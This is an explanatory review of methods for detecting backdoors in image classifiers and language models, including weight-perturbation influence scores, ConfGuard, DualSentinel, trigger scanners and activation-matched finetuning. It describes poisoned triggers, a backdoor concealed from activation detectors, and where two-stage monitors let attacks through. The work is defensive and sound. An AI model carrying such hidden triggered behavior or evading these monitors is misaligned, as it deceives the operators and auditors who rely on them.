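Suppose a model has just two weights, and the random changes have a variance of 1 in the first (sharp) and 4 in the second (flat). Normal losses depend only on the first weight, so their gradient is (1, 0). If a backdoor depends only on the second, its gradient is (0, 1) and its loss has zero correlation with normal losses. If the backdoor instead shares part of the normal mechanism, its gradient might be (0.6, 0.8). The covariance is then 0.6, the variance of the backdoor's loss is 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 4 = 2.92, and the correlation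 is 0.6/√2.92 = 0.35. If both weights had varied equally, the correlation would have been 0.6. The extra variance in the flat direction lowers the correlation, which makes a partly shared mechanism easier to detect.

Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. For normal images of handwritten digits, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient, compared with 1,605 for images with a trigger, so the backdoor did extend much further into flat directions. But their formula implies that if all the gradients point the same way, normal images should correlate with trusted ones only about 7% more strongly than triggered images do. The gradients of triggered images were less aligned with the trusted ones, which widens the gap. The researchers caution that larger models may behave differently.

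The argument also assumes that the fault came from a change designed to leave normal behavior unchanged. A model that misbehaves through the same mechanisms it uses for ordinary tasks might not show this signature.

### Image backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers that researchers have deliberately backdoored. Keenan and colleagues tested 25 combinations of attack and data set in which 5% of the training images had been poisoned. They measured performance with a defense rating:

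rating = (drop in attack success − drop in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing gets 0.5. One that lowers the attack's success rate by 90 percentage points and normal accuracy by 4 points gets 0.93. The best version of the new method that scores each image separately also averaged 0.93.

The next best method, STRIP, averaged 0.83 and relies on a form of surprise. It overlays the suspect image with various normal ones and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions. A trigger tends to force the same answer whatever the overlay, so STRIP flags images with unusually *low* entropy. It worked almost perfectly against some attacks, but on two of the four data sets it did no better than doing nothing against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image. The new method's ratings in those two cases were 0.91 and 0.96.

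These ratings are somewhat optimistic for both detectors, because the researchers chose each threshold to maximize the rating.

All the defenses did much worse when only 0.1% of the training images were poisoned. The new method's rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative. Part of the drop may occur because backdoors learned from so few images are unreliable. If a backdoor works only 40% of the time, even a perfect defense can lower its success by only 40 points, for a rating of 0.70. Still, a rating of 0.63 is little evidence that the method can find rare poisoning.

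Analyzing all the test images together raised the ratings to 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. Triggered images share a mechanism, so their losses move together and they form a cluster. Like other batch methods, this approach requires a set of inputs that already includes several attacks.

The method has no special advantage on inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In one test, the normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs and the anomalies were similar photographs from other collections. A version of the method modified to score images separately had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a simple nearest-neighbor detector.

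### Language-model backdoors

For language models, Keenan and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, to give the same short hostile reply when triggered. The first version's trigger was a fixed marker in the prompt, as in some of Anthropic's sleeper agents. For the second, each prompt began with a user's biography, and the model gave the reply only if the user was a software engineer. They trained the third to hide the difference between its activations on normal and triggered prompts.

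The table compares the new method with several one-class detectors that read activations. These include TED, which examines how an input's nearest neighbors change from layer to layer, and a variational autoencoder, which flags activations it can't reconstruct well. All figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | Fixed marker | Occupation in biography | Concealed in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
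| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Influence on trusted examples | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Activation-based detectors work well when the trigger is simple and well learned, so there is little reason to use a more complicated method in that case. But a detector based on Mahalanobis distance performs barely above chance when the trigger is an occupation. This is probably because biographies differ in many harmless ways, so a software engineer's biography produces activations well within the normal range. A perplexity filter on the prompt should also fail, since the text is not improbable.

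The new method also detected the fixed marker earlier in training. After only 1,024 training examples, the trigger worked 74% of the time. On the prompts where it worked, the new method had an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.779 for Mahalanobis distance. Results on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters were similar (0.987 and 0.790).

The result on the third model shows that the new method can detect a backdoor that is hidden from activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues didn't test an attack designed against the new method itself, so we don't know whether it would withstand one.

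A more basic concern is that the triggered reply was always the same few words, quite unlike a normal answer. Its loss might respond differently to changes in the weights because the text is different, even if the mechanism is the same. Two other results make this less worrying. A triggered image gets a label that many normal images also get, and the version that analyzes inputs together perfectly separated Bob from Alice on a quirky model that answered only "True" or "False". But neither result involves a language model writing long, varied answers, the kind of output most operators would want to monitor.

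### Backdoors that make the output too predictable

A reply that never changes is also easy to detect by its lack of surprise. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of a 10,000-example training set and trains for three rounds, the model trains on the target reply 3,000 times but on each normal example only three times. It therefore learns to produce the target with extreme confidence.

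The ConfGuard detector tracks the probability of the model's most likely token and raises an alarm if it exceeds 0.99 for more than ten tokens in a row. At that level of confidence, eleven tokens have a total surprisal of less than 0.2 bits. Ordinary text rarely stays this predictable for long, because sooner or later there are several reasonable ways to continue.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with a filter based on the prompt's perplexity, testing both on Llama 3.1 with five types of trigger. The table shows averages over the five trigger types for three collections of questions and conversations.

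| Test data | ConfGuard: caught | ConfGuard: false positives | Prompt perplexity: caught | Prompt perplexity: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 99.4% | 1.7% | 88.9% | 53.0% |
| UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% | 54.3% | 15.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 97.0% | 7.8% | 89.8% | 63.4% |

Both detectors use token probabilities, but surprise in the output was far more informative than surprise in the prompt. ConfGuard slowed the model by only 0.4%, but its false-positive rate on CommonsenseQA rose to 18.6% with Qwen2.5, which Wang and colleagues suspect had already been trained on similar questions.

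In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out that normal models are also very confident about some factual questions, so their detector works in two stages. The first looks for an "entropy lull", a stretch of output in which the entropy of the next-token probabilities is unusually low and steady. If it finds one, the second stage adds an instruction that changes the task and runs the model again. A normal model follows the new instruction, whereas a hijacked one tends to produce the same fixed text, with the same lull. Pang and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with almost no false positives, using only the token probabilities that a commercial service might provide.

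Low surprise can also help find a backdoor before anyone deploys the model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes BAIT, a scanner that tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of a target reply. BAIT then checks whether the model gives the continuation unusually high probability across many harmless prompts. It won both of the program's rounds on large language models.

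*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that combines entropy with other signals. The scanner gets a model to repeat text it memorized in training, collects strings that recur, and tests each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger should lower the entropy of the output, make the model's usual answer less likely, and draw little attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner identified 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed hostile reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

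It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code when a trigger appears, but the drop in entropy was weaker for these models. Insecure code can take many forms, so the output is less predictable than a fixed phrase. A detector that relies on low surprise alone would probably do worse on such backdoors. ConfGuard and DualSentinel, for example, are designed for fixed target text.

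All three of Keenan and colleagues' language-model backdoors had a fixed reply, yet none of the detectors they compared used the output's entropy or confidence. Such a detector might have caught even the biography backdoor with almost no extra computation, though that reply may be too short for ConfGuard, which usually needs a run of more than ten tokens. The comparison therefore shows that the new method beats activation-based detectors, but not that a surprise score would have missed these backdoors.

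### Trusted examples

A trusted set has to contain examples on which both the model's answers and the mechanism that produces them are normal. This is hard to ensure if the operator suspects that the model behaves well for the wrong reasons, because its good behavior on the trusted set could then come from the mechanism the operator wants to detect.

The comparison set can be small. With one attack on CIFAR-10, 50 comparison images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, though the method also used a separate set of trusted images to guide the weight changes. The language-model tests used 313 prompts for comparison and 4,096 to guide the weight changes.

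The method tolerates some contamination of the comparison images. When 5% of them contained the same trigger as the attack, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the version that averages over all comparison images, and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that keeps the best-matching class. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, because they activate a different mechanism in the model and so don't make the attack look normal.

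### Cost and the two-stage design

The method must run every input through the model once for each change to the weights. On a single H100, a powerful AI chip, this took about 12 seconds per example for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 26 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Checking a million prompts would take one H100 about 139 days with Gemma and 301 days with Llama. The per-example times are averages over a batch of 939 examples that shared the same changed weights, so checking a single prompt would probably take longer. On images, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 2,000. A similar reduction on language models would still leave the method about 30 times slower than the alternatives.

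Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the new method alongside activation-based detectors, not as a replacement for them. A fast activation monitor with a low threshold would select suspicious inputs, and the new method would check only those. If the monitor flagged 5% of prompts, the average time per prompt on Gemma would fall from 12 seconds to about 0.7.

Attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second. If we assume that the monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for normal and triggered prompts, a Mahalanobis monitor that flags 5% of normal prompts would pass on about 72% of prompts with the fixed marker, but only 14% of triggered prompts to the model that conceals its backdoor and 7% of prompts with the biography trigger. To pass on 95% of prompts with the biography trigger, it would have to flag about 93% of normal prompts, so the second stage would have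 to check almost every prompt. The design therefore works best on backdoors that the first stage can already detect, where the second stage mainly removes false alarms.

A better first stage might still use activations. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the normal computation but not the hidden one. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt is a sign of hidden behavior. Like the relative scores for unfamiliar text, this comparison removes much of the variation unrelated to the anomaly.

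The method detected triggers that depend on context. One backdoored model slanted its answers toward redistributing wealth only if a user both claimed a federal affiliation and asked for a policy position. Prompts that met both conditions scored about 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored about 3.7. The Mahalanobis results therefore don't mean that activations lack information about contextual triggers. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that a model trained to evade their detector couldn't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

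Their method doesn't depend on the model having memorized its poisoned data, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner does. When they tested that scanner on their own backdoored model, they found only weak evidence of such memorization.

Once the second model is ready, scoring a prompt takes only one pass through each model, which is fast enough for a first stage. But Haselhorst and colleagues designed the method for auditors, and they mainly measured whether prompts related to the trigger ranked near the top of a list. An operator would also need to know how many harmless prompts the method would flag in real traffic.
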